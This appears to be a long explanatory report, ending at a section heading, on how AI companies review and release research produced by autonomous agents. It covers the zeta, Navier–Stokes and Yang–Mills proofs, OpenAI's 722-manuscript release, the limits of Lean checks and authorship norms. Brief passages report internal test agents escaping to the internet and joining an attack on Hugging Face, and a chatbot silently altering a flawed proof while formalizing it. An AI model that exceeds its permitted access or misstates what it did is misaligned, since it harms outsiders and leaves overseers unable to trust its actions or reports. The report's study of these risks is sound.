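# How companies control the publication of research produced by autonomous AI systems

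## How AI-generated research comes to be published under a company's name

Several AI companies now publish research that their AI systems have largely produced. These systems, called research agents, carry out several steps of a research task by themselves, such as searching the literature, proving theorems, running code and writing up the results. In delegated research, people set the question or the limits, and a research agent does most of the remaining work. Publication controls are a company's rules for deciding which results may appear under its name. They specify who reviews a result, what the reviewers must check and record, who approves publication and who may refuse it. Companies developed these controls before research agents existed, for papers that employees wrote.

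Agents can produce results faster than people can understand them. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) describe giving groups of commercially available agents a scope, some papers and tools, but no scientific ideas. Within weeks the agents had produced notes, full-length draft papers and formal proofs on five subjects in optimization theory and the physical sciences. The researchers estimate that a full review would take them months. They found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, but they had not checked most of it, and nearly all of the work was theory. Human code review had likewise become the bottleneck at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, by June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

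Publishing relies on authors to check their work before anyone else sees it. Readers therefore take a company's name on a paper as a sign that somebody there has understood the result and will answer for it, but this may no longer be true when an AI system produced the research.

### One result, seven steps

In August 2026 Anthropic announced a theorem about the Riemann zeta function that one of its models had found. The published account, as Gusev and Bernal Neira retell it, is detailed enough for readers to follow the result through seven steps: choice of problem, run, selection, checking, write-up, release and correction.

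The Riemann hypothesis, open since 1859, holds that all the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on one line. An Anthropic employee with no mathematical training asked an unreleased model (one available only inside the company that developed it) to make a serious attempt at the hypothesis, and left every mathematical choice to the model. It did not prove the hypothesis, but it proved that more than 66% of the zeros lie on the line, where the best earlier figure was about 42%. The employee had picked a famous problem, and the model found a different one it could solve. Finding such a problem used to take years of training, because a researcher had to guess which questions were both open and within reach.

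During the run, the model generated more than 600 initial ideas, coordinated about sixty subagents and wrote some 31 million tokens, or roughly 23 million words. Reading that much at 250 words a minute, forty hours a week, would take about nine months. In delegated research, the agents decide which lines of work to pursue and which to drop, as a researcher working by hand does every day. People set limits beforehand through the instructions, tools, accessible data and budget. These limits matter much more when a run can start physical experiments. In *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery*, Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) call for explicit authorization boundaries and audit trails for such agents, and consider loose instructions in ordinary language an inadequate safeguard.

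Someone then has to choose which results to publish, though an agent can rank the candidates itself. A company with thousands of runs has far more to choose from than a scientist with three promising ideas. Aletheia, Google DeepMind's agent for mathematics, went through 700 open problems. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) counts four that it solved autonomously with answers that experts confirmed as correct and apparently new. A reader who hears only about the four will think better of Aletheia than one who hears about all 700. Leaving out the failures doesn't affect whether a theorem is true, but it can invalidate an experimental result. If a company runs twenty independent tests for effects that do not exist, each at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is 64%. A company used to discarding its failures in mathematics would therefore have to stop doing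 so in biology.

The greatest advantage of mathematics is in checking results. Human mathematicians read the zeta argument, and reviewers examined specific gaps. The proof was also formalized, meaning that the theorem and its proof were translated into Lean, the language most such projects use, so that a computer could check every step. Software can thus do the line-by-line reading that referees find hardest, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the English one and that nobody has proved it before.

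Laboratory science has no equivalent. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) describes A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that reported making dozens of inorganic compounds. The robots had certainly made something, but critics later questioned how the lab had identified the compounds and disputed what they were.

Human mathematicians condensed the model's zeta argument before publication. Agents can write papers too, but authors have always caught some of their mistakes while writing, because a paragraph that is hard to write clearly often hides a gap in the argument. If an agent drafts the paper and nobody rewrites it, the company loses that check without having decided to.

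The write-up also determines what readers can learn about where a result came from. A provenance record covers the model, prompts, data, tools, human interventions and earlier work behind a result. Complete records seem to be rare. Among 24 research systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% came with public code, but only 38% with the random seeds or execution traces that an outsider needs to reproduce a run. The sample is small and mostly from AI research, so the percentages are a rough guide. Provenance details matter even in a public archive. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) notes that the repository of Aletheia's prompts and responses includes two outputs that Aletheia did not produce, which a reader learns from the README file.

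An agent with network access and an account could post a paper by itself, so permission and timing are what matter at the release step. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that a smooth outside force can make solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, break down in finite time. About ten thousand agents running an unreleased model had worked on the proof for 88 hours, and formalizing and checking it in Lean took another 17. When Gusev and Bernal Neira wrote later that month, independent mathematicians had not finished reviewing the 166-page report. The first two outside papers on the construction took it as given and studied what it depended on.

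Correction, the last step, can go on for years. The zeta theorem has raised few problems at this stage so far, since an independent proof by another method recovered the same bounds. When an objection arrives, an agent can look for the error, repair the argument and draft the notice, but it cannot be the accountable owner, the named person who answers for a published result and its correction. That person needs the records, and perhaps the model, long after the company has started using a newer one. For laboratory research, the owner may also need the samples.

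### Degrees of autonomy

Companies and researchers use several scales to describe how much research work they hand over to AI. Anthropic borrowed its scale from a research organization, and Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) defines the levels. At level 0, AI adds nothing. At level 1 it is occasionally convenient, at level 2 it speeds up parts of a task, and at level 3 it does large chunks under close human direction. At level 4, which Anthropic writes as AL4 and calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a high-level request while a human supervises, corrects its course and approves the output. At level 5, AI works with little or no human involvement.

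Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, and did not reach level 5 in any of the areas measured. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic calculated these figures itself from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company concedes that there is no standard method for this and that using AI to rate AI-generated work carries risks. The figures cover the building of AI models, so they don't measure the share of Anthropic's papers that Claude wrote.

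The definition of AL4 requires a human to approve the output but not to understand it. This matters for publication because a company could work at AL4 whether its approver has gone through every lemma or read only the abstract.

In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, the February 2026 paper that introduced the AI system Aletheia, Tony Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a scale for rating mathematical results. Each result gets a letter for who did the mathematics (H for primarily human, C for collaboration between humans and AI, A for essentially autonomous) and a number for its significance, from 0 for negligible novelty, through 2 for publishable research, to 4 for a landmark breakthrough. They gave A2 to a paper on eigenweights, a family of constants from number theory. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* credits Aletheia with all of that paper's mathematics, from understanding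 the problem to the final calculations, although humans had set the task.

Keeping the two ratings separate helps a company because a minor lemma and a historic theorem can be equally autonomous but need very different scrutiny. It also makes the numbers easy to misread, since DeepMind uses a 4 for a landmark result, regardless of autonomy, and Epoch AI uses it for a degree of delegation, however trivial the task. In *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide for mathematicians and machine-learning researchers, 4 is the highest level, at which a person provides an idea and a plan and the agent runs experiments for hours or days.

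None of these scales measures whether a result is right. Ding and colleagues found nine systems with what they call closed-loop autonomy, in which results feed back into the next round of work. Seven re-ran work mechanically, and only one of the nine, which predates language-model agents, had outside validation within the loop.

### What ordinary review assumes

Companies that publish research commonly put a paper through four kinds of review, including scientific and legal review, though the order and names vary. Scientific reviewers, usually colleagues, check whether the result is correct and worth publishing. Lawyers check contracts, data rights and patents. In most countries, publishing an invention before filing a patent application destroys the right to a patent, but the United States allows a one-year grace period. Courts in the United States and Britain have refused to accept an AI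 system as an inventor, so a patent lawyer also has to find out what a human contributed. The patent review takes little time for a pure theorem, which can't be patented as such, and much longer for a new catalyst or drug.

Security reviewers look for trade secrets and details that could help an attacker, and their review can conflict with the provenance record. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an outside evaluator's study rather than a company paper, shows how strong the pressure for secrecy can be. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep confidential information from speeding up other AI developers. METR could still disclose that the redactions existed. Explaining how an unreleased model reached a theorem would involve much the same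 kind of confidential information.

Communications staff review the wording, where a small omission can matter. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, for example, concerns versions of the problem in which an outside force drives the fluid, but most people who use the problem's name mean a version without one. A headline that omits the outside force is false even if the proof is correct.

All four reviews depend on an author who can answer questions. The colleague asks why a step holds, the lawyer asks where the data came from, and the press officer asks whether "solved" is a fair description. When an AI agent did the research, the employee who submits the paper may have to ask the agent for the answers, in which case the reviewers are examining the agent's account of its own work.

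### Why an AI system cannot be the author

Journals faced this problem early, when chatbots began to appear in bylines, and based their response on responsibility rather than the amount of work done. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many medical journals follow, sets four conditions for authorship. An author must contribute substantially to the work, help to draft or critically revise the paper, approve the final version, and agree to be accountable for all of it. A research agent can plausibly do the first two. Since 2023, the committee has objected to listing AI tools as authors because they cannot be responsible for the accuracy, integrity and originality of the work. It requires human authors to disclose their use of these tools and take responsibility for the output.

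The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals and publishers across disciplines, reached the same conclusion in a 2023 position statement. It adds as a reason that an AI tool is not a legal entity, so it cannot declare a conflict of interest or manage copyright and licenses.

The ICMJE wrote for medicine, but its reasoning applies equally to a theorem. These rules do not cover a company that posts a report on its own website, where no editor asks for a human author and the byline can be the company's name alone. Such a company has to write its own rule if it wants an accountable owner for each result.

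### Using a model, publishing its results, releasing it

A company can decide separately whether to use a model internally, publish the model's findings, and let outsiders run the model, but people often argue about these as if they were one decision.

A company that uses a model only internally makes no claim to readers, but that use can still affect outsiders. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal security tests reached the internet, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on another company, Hugging Face. When a company publishes a result, it makes a public claim without releasing the model. Anthropic published the zeta theorem this way, and OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes result and, in October 2026, several hundred manuscripts. A mathematician with a Lean proof can check such a theorem without the model, but cannot find out how often the model fails or how much help it had.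 Releasing the model would let outsiders test this, but would also let them use it for purposes the company never intended.

A good reason to withhold a model may not be a reason to withhold a theorem it produced, and a correct theorem is not evidence that the model is safe to release. Access to the model matters somewhat less for laboratory results, because an outsider who doubts a measurement needs to repeat the experiment more than to examine the model run that suggested it.

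There are five positions on how strict the controls should be. The first is that companies should publish promptly, say plainly what they have not checked, and correct mistakes in public. The second is that companies should release no result until a named person understands it well enough to defend it. The third, held by some critics, is that companies should hold back results from unreleased models, since outsiders cannot examine how those results were produced. The fourth is that the approval level, meaning the rank and number of people who must agree, should depend on the harm that a wrong or dangerous result could do. The fifth is that companies should replace full review of every result with a process audit, which checks how a company produces its results and examines a sample of them.

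## The case for publishing promptly and correcting in public

Mathematicians and physicists have posted papers online before peer review since the early 1990s. These preprints let colleagues use a result, or find errors in it, long before a journal accepts it. Supporters of prompt publication want AI companies to treat the output of research agents the same way. OpenAI moved towards this practice during 2026, and most of the evidence on how well the practice works comes from OpenAI's releases.

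### What delay costs

Researchers outside a company can build on its results only once they are published. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved the unit-distance conjecture. Paul Erdős had asked in 1946 how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and he conjectured that this number grows only slightly faster than the number of points. The model found arrangements that exceed this limit. By August other researchers had written at least five papers that build on the disproof, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. One disproves a conjecture about sums and products of real numbers, and another is about how long a computer needs to find the two points in a set that are furthest apart.

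Delay can also lead researchers to duplicate work. In September 2026 OpenAI's models produced what the company calls a proof that Yang–Mills theory, the equations physicists use for three of the four fundamental forces, has a rigorous mathematical basis. OpenAI waited for a Lean formalization before it told anyone. *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, a post on a blog hosted by Columbia University's mathematics department, quotes OpenAI as dating the written proof to 9 September and the finished formalization to 16 October. OpenAI announced the result on 26 October. Meanwhile, Levent Alpöge and Ethan Sussman had been working on the same theory in the open, and had posted a manuscript of about a thousand pages on its three-dimensional version. For almost seven weeks they could not have known that OpenAI believed it had settled the four-dimensional version.

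No company employs specialists in every subfield where a research agent can produce a theorem, so publication also brings in expertise that the company lacks. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager, Kevin Weil, wrote on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, objected immediately. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that "open" on his site means only that he doesn't know of a solution, and that GPT-5 had found existing papers he had missed. The researchers involved admitted the mistake and deleted most of their posts. Bloom was especially well placed to catch this error, and he caught it because the claim was public, though OpenAI could also have asked him beforehand.

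Secrecy can keep people like Bloom from challenging a bad claim. When OpenAI announced the Yang–Mills result, it let five outside physicists decide when to release the 1,147-page proof, and they withheld it for about a month. *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, a later post on the Columbia blog, complains that this left knowledgeable readers unable to challenge claims its writer considers misleading. The complaint is fair, but it applies to announcing a result while withholding the text. OpenAI could also have avoided the problem by announcing nothing until its reviewers were satisfied, although Alpöge and Sussman would then have worked for longer without knowing about the result.

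### What a Lean check guarantees

Supporters of prompt publication can also argue that software now does much of the checking that used to justify delay. A small core program in Lean checks that each step of a formalized proof follows from the definitions, the accepted axioms and the steps before it. If the check succeeds, the formal statement follows from the axioms, whether a person or an AI system wrote the proof. If a sign error breaks the argument, the step that depends on the wrong sign won't compile.

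This guarantee covers only the formal statement, which may not match the English one. Suppose someone mistakenly writes a definition that no object can satisfy. Any theorem about all objects of that type will pass the check, because no counterexample exists, but it will be worthless.

Real mismatches are subtler, and experts can disagree about them. On 10 November the five physicists said they were satisfied with the Yang–Mills proof. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they had checked whether the formalization, about a million lines of code, matched the problem, and that they did not claim to understand the written proof fully. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, on the Columbia blog, disputes that it matches. The official description of the prize problem excludes a weak form of existence unless the proof also establishes further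 properties, and the post's writer argues that OpenAI has only the weak form. He doesn't dispute that the code compiles, but a proof checker cannot settle whether the theorem answers the question.

A Lean check also does not verify the written proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) demonstrate this in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* with a school-level example. They gave a chatbot a flawed proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 that product is −1, while the expression equals 1. When asked to write the argument in Lean, the chatbot silently corrected the factors to (x − 1)²(x + 1) and produced a valid proof, but the argument the user had submitted was still wrong.

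Bastounis and colleagues found differences of this kind between OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean code, including an estimate that needs four extra derivatives in the paper and five in the code. They argue that the code cannot show that the paper is right, so the paper needs the same refereeing as any other, though they do not say it is wrong. This matters because mathematicians read proofs to learn methods, and a sound proof of the main theorem in a separate file does not protect someone who borrows a faulty lemma from the paper. They also prove that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the classic example of a question that no program can answer in every case. This theorem concerns the worst case, so a mathematician can still compare a particular statement with its translation, but it makes it unlikely that companies can automate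 the comparison completely.

The axioms also need checking. Lean lets an author skip a step by writing "sorry", or add new axioms, and a proof that assumes its own conclusion as an axiom will compile. Both are easy to detect, because one command lists every axiom a theorem depends on, and most of Lean's mathematical library uses only three standard ones. A company could publish this list with each result with almost no effort.

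Checking a proof in Lean doesn't establish that the result is new or important. If someone had formalized correct versions of the ten Erdős solutions that GPT-5 found in the literature in 2025, Lean would have accepted all ten, even though the claim that they were new was false.

### From First Proof to the ten results of August

OpenAI's first large test of public correction in 2026 was a challenge called First Proof. Entrants had a week to get their AI models to solve ten research-level questions, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten and posted every attempt on 14 February.

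Six days later, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reported that at least five of the company's attempts had a high chance of being correct. OpenAI had initially thought its attempt at problem 2 was likely correct too, but changed its mind after reading the organizers' official commentary and other people's analysis. So one of the six attempts that OpenAI had at some point thought likely correct failed within a week. Six is a tiny sample, but these were proofs that the company had singled out as its best.

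In the same account, OpenAI openly described how staff had helped the model. They had sometimes suggested that it retry strategies that had looked promising, asked it to expand parts of proofs after experts commented, and passed text back and forth between it and ChatGPT for verification and style. For some problems, they picked the best of several attempts. OpenAI conceded that this was messier than a controlled evaluation should be. These admissions help readers judge what the model can do alone, and OpenAI made them in the same week that it corrected the result.

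However, First Proof was unusually well suited to public correction, because the people who set the problems had already solved them and could compare submissions with a known answer. A wrong proof of an open problem can stand until someone works through it, since there is no answer to check it against.

OpenAI turned to outside mathematicians before publishing its unit-distance disproof in May. Mentat's *The redemption proof* (2026) counts nine who took up the model's counterexample, including Bloom, who put his name to the paper verifying it. The company had reason to be careful after the Erdős episode, which eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* cited as grounds for doubting the new claim. Because experts had already examined the result, the five follow-up papers that built on it are better evidence for publishing soon after a check than for publishing without one.

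On 1 August OpenAI released ten results from an internal version of Astra, its next major model. People prepared the manuscripts with the model, which then formalized each argument in Lean. OpenAI also published the model's narration of its reasoning for each solution. It took responsibility for the correctness of the proofs and credited the mathematical arguments to the system. This practice is more cautious than "prompt publication" suggests, because every result had a human editor and a machine check.

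The problem in August was OpenAI's description of the results, which no proof checker examines. The announcement originally claimed that the problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". Mathematicians soon objected that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* describes one of them, the construction of a "non-sofic" group, which simpler groups cannot approximate in a particular way. Its key step combined ideas from papers of 2016 and 2019, so mathematicians had been making progress. OpenAI then changed the announcement to say that each result "resolves or makes substantial progress on a long-standing open problem". This claim is weaker and easier to defend, but the revised page does not mention the earlier wording, so later readers cannot see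 that OpenAI corrected it.

The stated cost is also unclear. According to the revised page, finding solutions to "these problems" would cost roughly $2,000 in total at the prices of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which is about $200 per result. The programmer Simon Willison, writing on the day of the release, understood the company to mean less than $2,000 for each problem, which is less than $20,000 for all ten. Willison (2026) also noticed that OpenAI had not disclosed how many problems it had spent money on without finding a solution. Without that number, the cost of a discovery can't be calculated from either figure.

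Outsiders had to wait only about five weeks to try Astra, the model behind these ten results. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reports that it was released in September as GPT-6 Astra.

### The October release

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts at once in a public repository on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A different model, still unreleased, had produced them. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the company drew on recommendations from the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), a panel of mathematicians who had urged companies to publish promptly.

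OpenAI sorted the 722 manuscripts into 372 families, each of which may contain a main result, companion arguments, consequences and alternative proofs, so there are fewer discoveries than manuscripts. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company had posed about 4,000 problems to the model during an internal evaluation. If each family answered one problem, the model produced publishable results for about 9% of the 4,000. OpenAI published only the results it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

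Most results came from one fixed procedure, which used on average the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium service. OpenAI named two exceptions, a paper on a region where the Riemann zeta function has no zeros and a proof of the Hodge conjecture for a class of geometric objects called CM abelian varieties. People had edited the zeta paper for readability. In August people had prepared every manuscript, but by October human editing was unusual enough for OpenAI to mention it.

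About 42% of the 372 main results came with a Lean formalization, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). About 216 did not. OpenAI presented the collection as raw research data rather than finished papers, and warned in the repository's introduction that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". It promised to record corrections as new versions and keep the old ones public, which is clearly better than deleting posts or silently rewording a web page.

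OpenAI disclosed less about the runs. It published summaries of the model's reasoning for ten families, but not the prompts or the model's name. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that the company also gave no computing times for individual problems, against its advisers' recommendations. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, but readers could not verify that claim by inspecting the proofs.

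### The first corrections

Less than a day later, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces all three withdrawals to one sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction the other two depended on. OpenAI attached a note to each of the three explaining the gap. It also revised 14 other manuscripts. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), the revisions repaired proofs, corrected claims, clarified hypotheses and dependencies, and updated one outdated citation.

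Sources disagree about who found the sign error. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credits an internal audit. Infobae, summarizing Scientific American, reports that the company withdrew the papers after experts detected a significant error, which suggests that outsiders found it. Both could be true if several people noticed the error on the same day. If outsiders found it, publication exposed within hours an error that the company had missed for weeks. If OpenAI's own audit found it, the company could have run the audit before 6 October and kept the three papers out of the release, delaying it by perhaps a day.

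Fakti, again drawing on Retraction Watch, quotes an OpenAI representative as acknowledging that the company published about half the results without full verification. OpenAI added that it welcomed peer review and would withdraw any results it could not fix.

On 26 October the company added two manuscripts to the repository, one on the behavior of waves and one claiming to disprove the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held belief about how slow some computations must be. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* describes this as part of an experiment with three ways of releasing results. OpenAI published the mathematics itself. For the computer science, it published the model's output and asked an outside group to explain it. It left the physics to the group that withheld the Yang–Mills proof. In November, Mehta's *Axiom Math wants to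 keep AI slop out of mathematics* put the October release at 719 manuscripts, 722 less the three withdrawn on the first day. There seem to have been no reports of further withdrawals up to the beginning of December, though a journalist's count could miss smaller revisions.

Three of the 722 manuscripts (0.4%) were withdrawn and 14 (1.9%) were revised. These rates are minimums, because they count only the mistakes that had been found after one day, in a collection that nobody had read through. If readers had by then carefully checked a tenth of the manuscripts, and the rest were no better, the same three withdrawals would point to about thirty in total, or 4%. Nobody has published how much careful reading took place, so the rates cannot be corrected in this way. The lack of complaints since October is hard to interpret for the same reason, since it could mean that the proofs are sound or that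 nobody has read them.

The figures also look better because the denominator includes manuscripts whose main theorem had already passed a Lean check, where a fatal error is much less likely. If the manuscripts had formalizations in the same proportion as the main results, about 420 had none, and three failures among those would be 0.7%. One shared error led to three withdrawals, so the number of withdrawals depends on how many papers rely on a faulty lemma as well as on how often the model makes errors. The 14 revisions include a citation fix as well as repaired proofs, so at least 1.9% of manuscripts needed some change, but the share with wrong theorems could be lower. Estimating the true error rate would require checking a random sample.

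### Objections from mathematicians

Alex Townsend of Cornell University thinks OpenAI should have announced the manuscripts with Lean proofs first, given how skeptical mathematicians are of AI. According to Infobae, he was not surprised that one error had spread through several papers. Under his proposal, OpenAI would publish verified results promptly and hold the rest, so the delay would depend on how long formalization takes. OpenAI took 17 hours to formalize its Navier–Stokes proof and 37 days for the much longer Yang–Mills one. A few weeks is short compared with refereeing at mathematical journals, which often takes a year or more. OpenAI evidently found such a wait acceptable, since it delayed the Yang–Mills announcement.

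Requiring verification before publication would delay some fields longer than others. Formalizing a theorem requires formal versions of everything it relies on, and in algebraic geometry much of that groundwork was missing. An employee of Axiom Math, a startup that builds software for verified mathematics, described the subject to TechCrunch as a "huge black hole" in formalized mathematics. Mehta reports that in November the startup finished formalizing the field's main online reference, which runs to about 7,650 pages, in some 16 million lines of code. Until such groundwork exists, the requirement could hold back correct theorems in a whole field for years. Townsend's argument is the stronger one wherever a Lean proof is a few weeks off. Elsewhere, a company has to choose between human review and a plain warning label.

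Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London and an expert on Lean, looked at thirty of the manuscripts in his area. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a formal verification. Either one in thirty or one in seven is far below the 42% for the whole collection, so a number theorist who relied on the headline figure would have badly overestimated how much of the field's work had been checked by computer. OpenAI's outside readers dealt with this better than the press did. Within a day, *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) offered a guide to more than a hundred families in computer science, combinatorics and related subjects, with a badge on each one that had a Lean proof.

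Buzzard also expects the mathematical community to take time to accept these results. The weakest assumption in the case for prompt publication is that outside experts, who know more than any company does, will be willing to read what is published. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found even the forty-page list of abstracts overwhelming. A senior mathematician tried the paper on one of his favorite problems and found it so unintelligible that he would have rejected it as a journal editor, according to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026). Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of the texts if a stranger had emailed them to him. But Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the papers he had looked at cited other people's work better than before.

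Correcting papers in public depends on experts reading them, but readers are scarce and may not take on the work. Nine mathematicians examined the unit-distance disproof in May. At that rate, the 372 families would need more than 3,300 expert assignments, for papers that took about three hours of computing each. OpenAI has promised to pay for workshops and conferences on the results but has set no dates.

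Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to turn out to be correct or fixable. He also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, and worries most about the results without Lean proofs. Yet he mainly demands more openness. He wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that its model failed to solve, and he would treat the claim about single prompts as unverified until outsiders can run the model. Other mathematicians suspect that the model made up some of the questions, since they doubt that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of them. OpenAI did not answer Scientific American's question about this.

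Supporters of prompt publication can accept nearly everything Sutherland asks for. Releasing the list of 4,000 problems would take little effort, show how often the model fails, and spare other people from trying the same method on the same problems. A company that publishes its successes within weeks but keeps its failures private is following only the part of the policy that suits it.

### Unchecked results outside mathematics

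The case is much weaker in experimental science. Anyone with the right training can find a sign error by reading the paper, and a correct proof needs no evidence beyond what is on the page. But a wrong measurement can look perfect on paper, and to find it a second laboratory may have to make the compound again or breed another group of mice, which takes money as well as time. The critics who disputed the new compounds from A-Lab, a robotic laboratory, could work from published data, but reading would not have revealed a fault in the samples.

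Avoiding duplicated work is also a weaker reason to publish promptly in experimental science than in mathematics. A second independent proof of a theorem adds little beyond some extra confidence, but science needs experimental results to be confirmed independently. If one group publishes early, its result can bias the other towards the expected answer.

Prompt publication carries a different risk when people act on the findings. A false theorem about abelian varieties wastes a few specialists' time before it is withdrawn, but a false claim that a drug is safe at a certain dose can reach doctors and patients within days, and a public correction doesn't help someone who has already taken that dose. Some practices from OpenAI's October release would still suit a laboratory: labels that separate checked results from unchecked ones, dated versions, and withdrawal notes that explain the fault.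 They help only after a company has decided that a result is safe to publish unchecked, and that decision is difficult in much of medicine and chemistry.

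## The case for requiring a person who understands the result

Mathematicians expect a paper's authors to understand its argument, to have checked it themselves and to take full responsibility for it. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), the recommendations issued on 29 September by the nine-member advisory group AGMAI, starts from this norm. People who hold the second position want AI companies to follow the norm too. A company would publish a result only once a named person, on its staff or working with it, understood the result well enough to defend it to specialists.

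### Who pays for the checking

An author who understands a proof has already done the slowest part of checking it. If a company publishes without such an author, somebody else has to do that work. Suppose a doctoral student is two years into a problem when a company posts a machine-written solution. She now has to choose between two burdens she never agreed to: checking a long proof that nobody at the company can explain, or continuing to work on a problem that may already be solved.

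By June 2026, journal editors were already receiving more AI-written proofs than they could vet, according to Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use*. Leslie Ann Goldberg, head of computer science at the University of Oxford, points out in The Indian Express' *Why hundreds of mathematicians have backed a declaration against unchecked AI use* that inaccurate AI drafts are easy to produce and that their errors are likely to spread as people build on them. OpenAI accepted part of this in February, when it posted its First Proof attempts and wrote that correctness in such problems is hard to establish without expert review.

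Supporters also argue that understanding is the main thing mathematicians produce. Collas (2026) quotes the geometer William Thurston making this point in 1994. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, an open letter of 11 September published by Tao (2026), 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, call problem-solving a proxy for conceptual understanding. The proxy used to work well because a person who settled a famous problem nearly always had a new idea and could explain it, but when a research agent settles one, there may be nobody who had the idea and can explain it.

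When OpenAI released ten results in August, it argued that claiming human authorship for a proof generated entirely by AI would misrepresent how the proof came about. The company is right that naming an employee as the discoverer would be false. But it could credit the discovery to its system and still meet the norm that a person understands the result, by naming someone who has learned the proof. A person can understand a proof without having discovered it, as a lecturer does when teaching an old theorem.

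A company can correct some mistakes without someone who understands the result. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of its October release, and nobody has claimed that its staff understood the whole collection. But withdrawing a paper is one of an accountable owner's easier duties. A reader may ask whether a lemma still holds under a weaker assumption, or whether the method would work in five dimensions. An owner who doesn't understand the paper can only pass the question to the model, and can't judge the answer.

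### How much understanding is enough

A company that adopts this rule needs a way to tell whether someone understands a result. A specialist might need an hour to learn exactly what a theorem claims and assumes. Checking every step takes much longer, though Lean can do most of the checking. Explaining why the method works and where it would fail is harder still, and no proof checker can do it.

Mathematicians already test understanding informally by having someone give a talk and answer questions. AGMAI describes such talks as a normal part of publishing an important result. A company could have the proposed owner present the proof to an outside specialist for two hours, without access to the model. This would take little time compared with the research, and would quickly expose someone who had read only the abstract.

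Some proofs may be too long for anyone to pass this test alone. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, raises this objection in *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). His example is the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups. Many authors contributed to the proof, which is thousands of pages long, and he argues that no individual can fully absorb it. He expects groups of mathematicians to interpret AI-generated proofs in the same way, and doesn't think this is necessarily a flaw.

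The example shows that no one person has to understand the whole proof, but each part needs someone who understands it. Daniel Gorenstein, who had led the classification of finite simple groups, announced in 1983 that it was complete, but the part on quasithin groups was unfinished. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith did not publish the missing argument until 2004. Specialists could find and repair the gap because they knew the surrounding parts well. If a machine wrote a new proof of the same length, there might be nobody who knew any part of it.

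The organizers of a two-day meeting of 32 mathematicians at Harvard in October accept that coauthors can share the understanding of a paper. Their report, Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), suggests that large groups could assign roles such as investigation, analysis, validation and writing, as laboratory scientists do. If the roles are not clearly separated, the authors should collectively understand the paper "at a granular level". The report adds that neither formal nor AI-based checking replaces this responsibility. For a long proof, a company could therefore name several owners and state which part each is responsible for.

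### AGMAI's two routes

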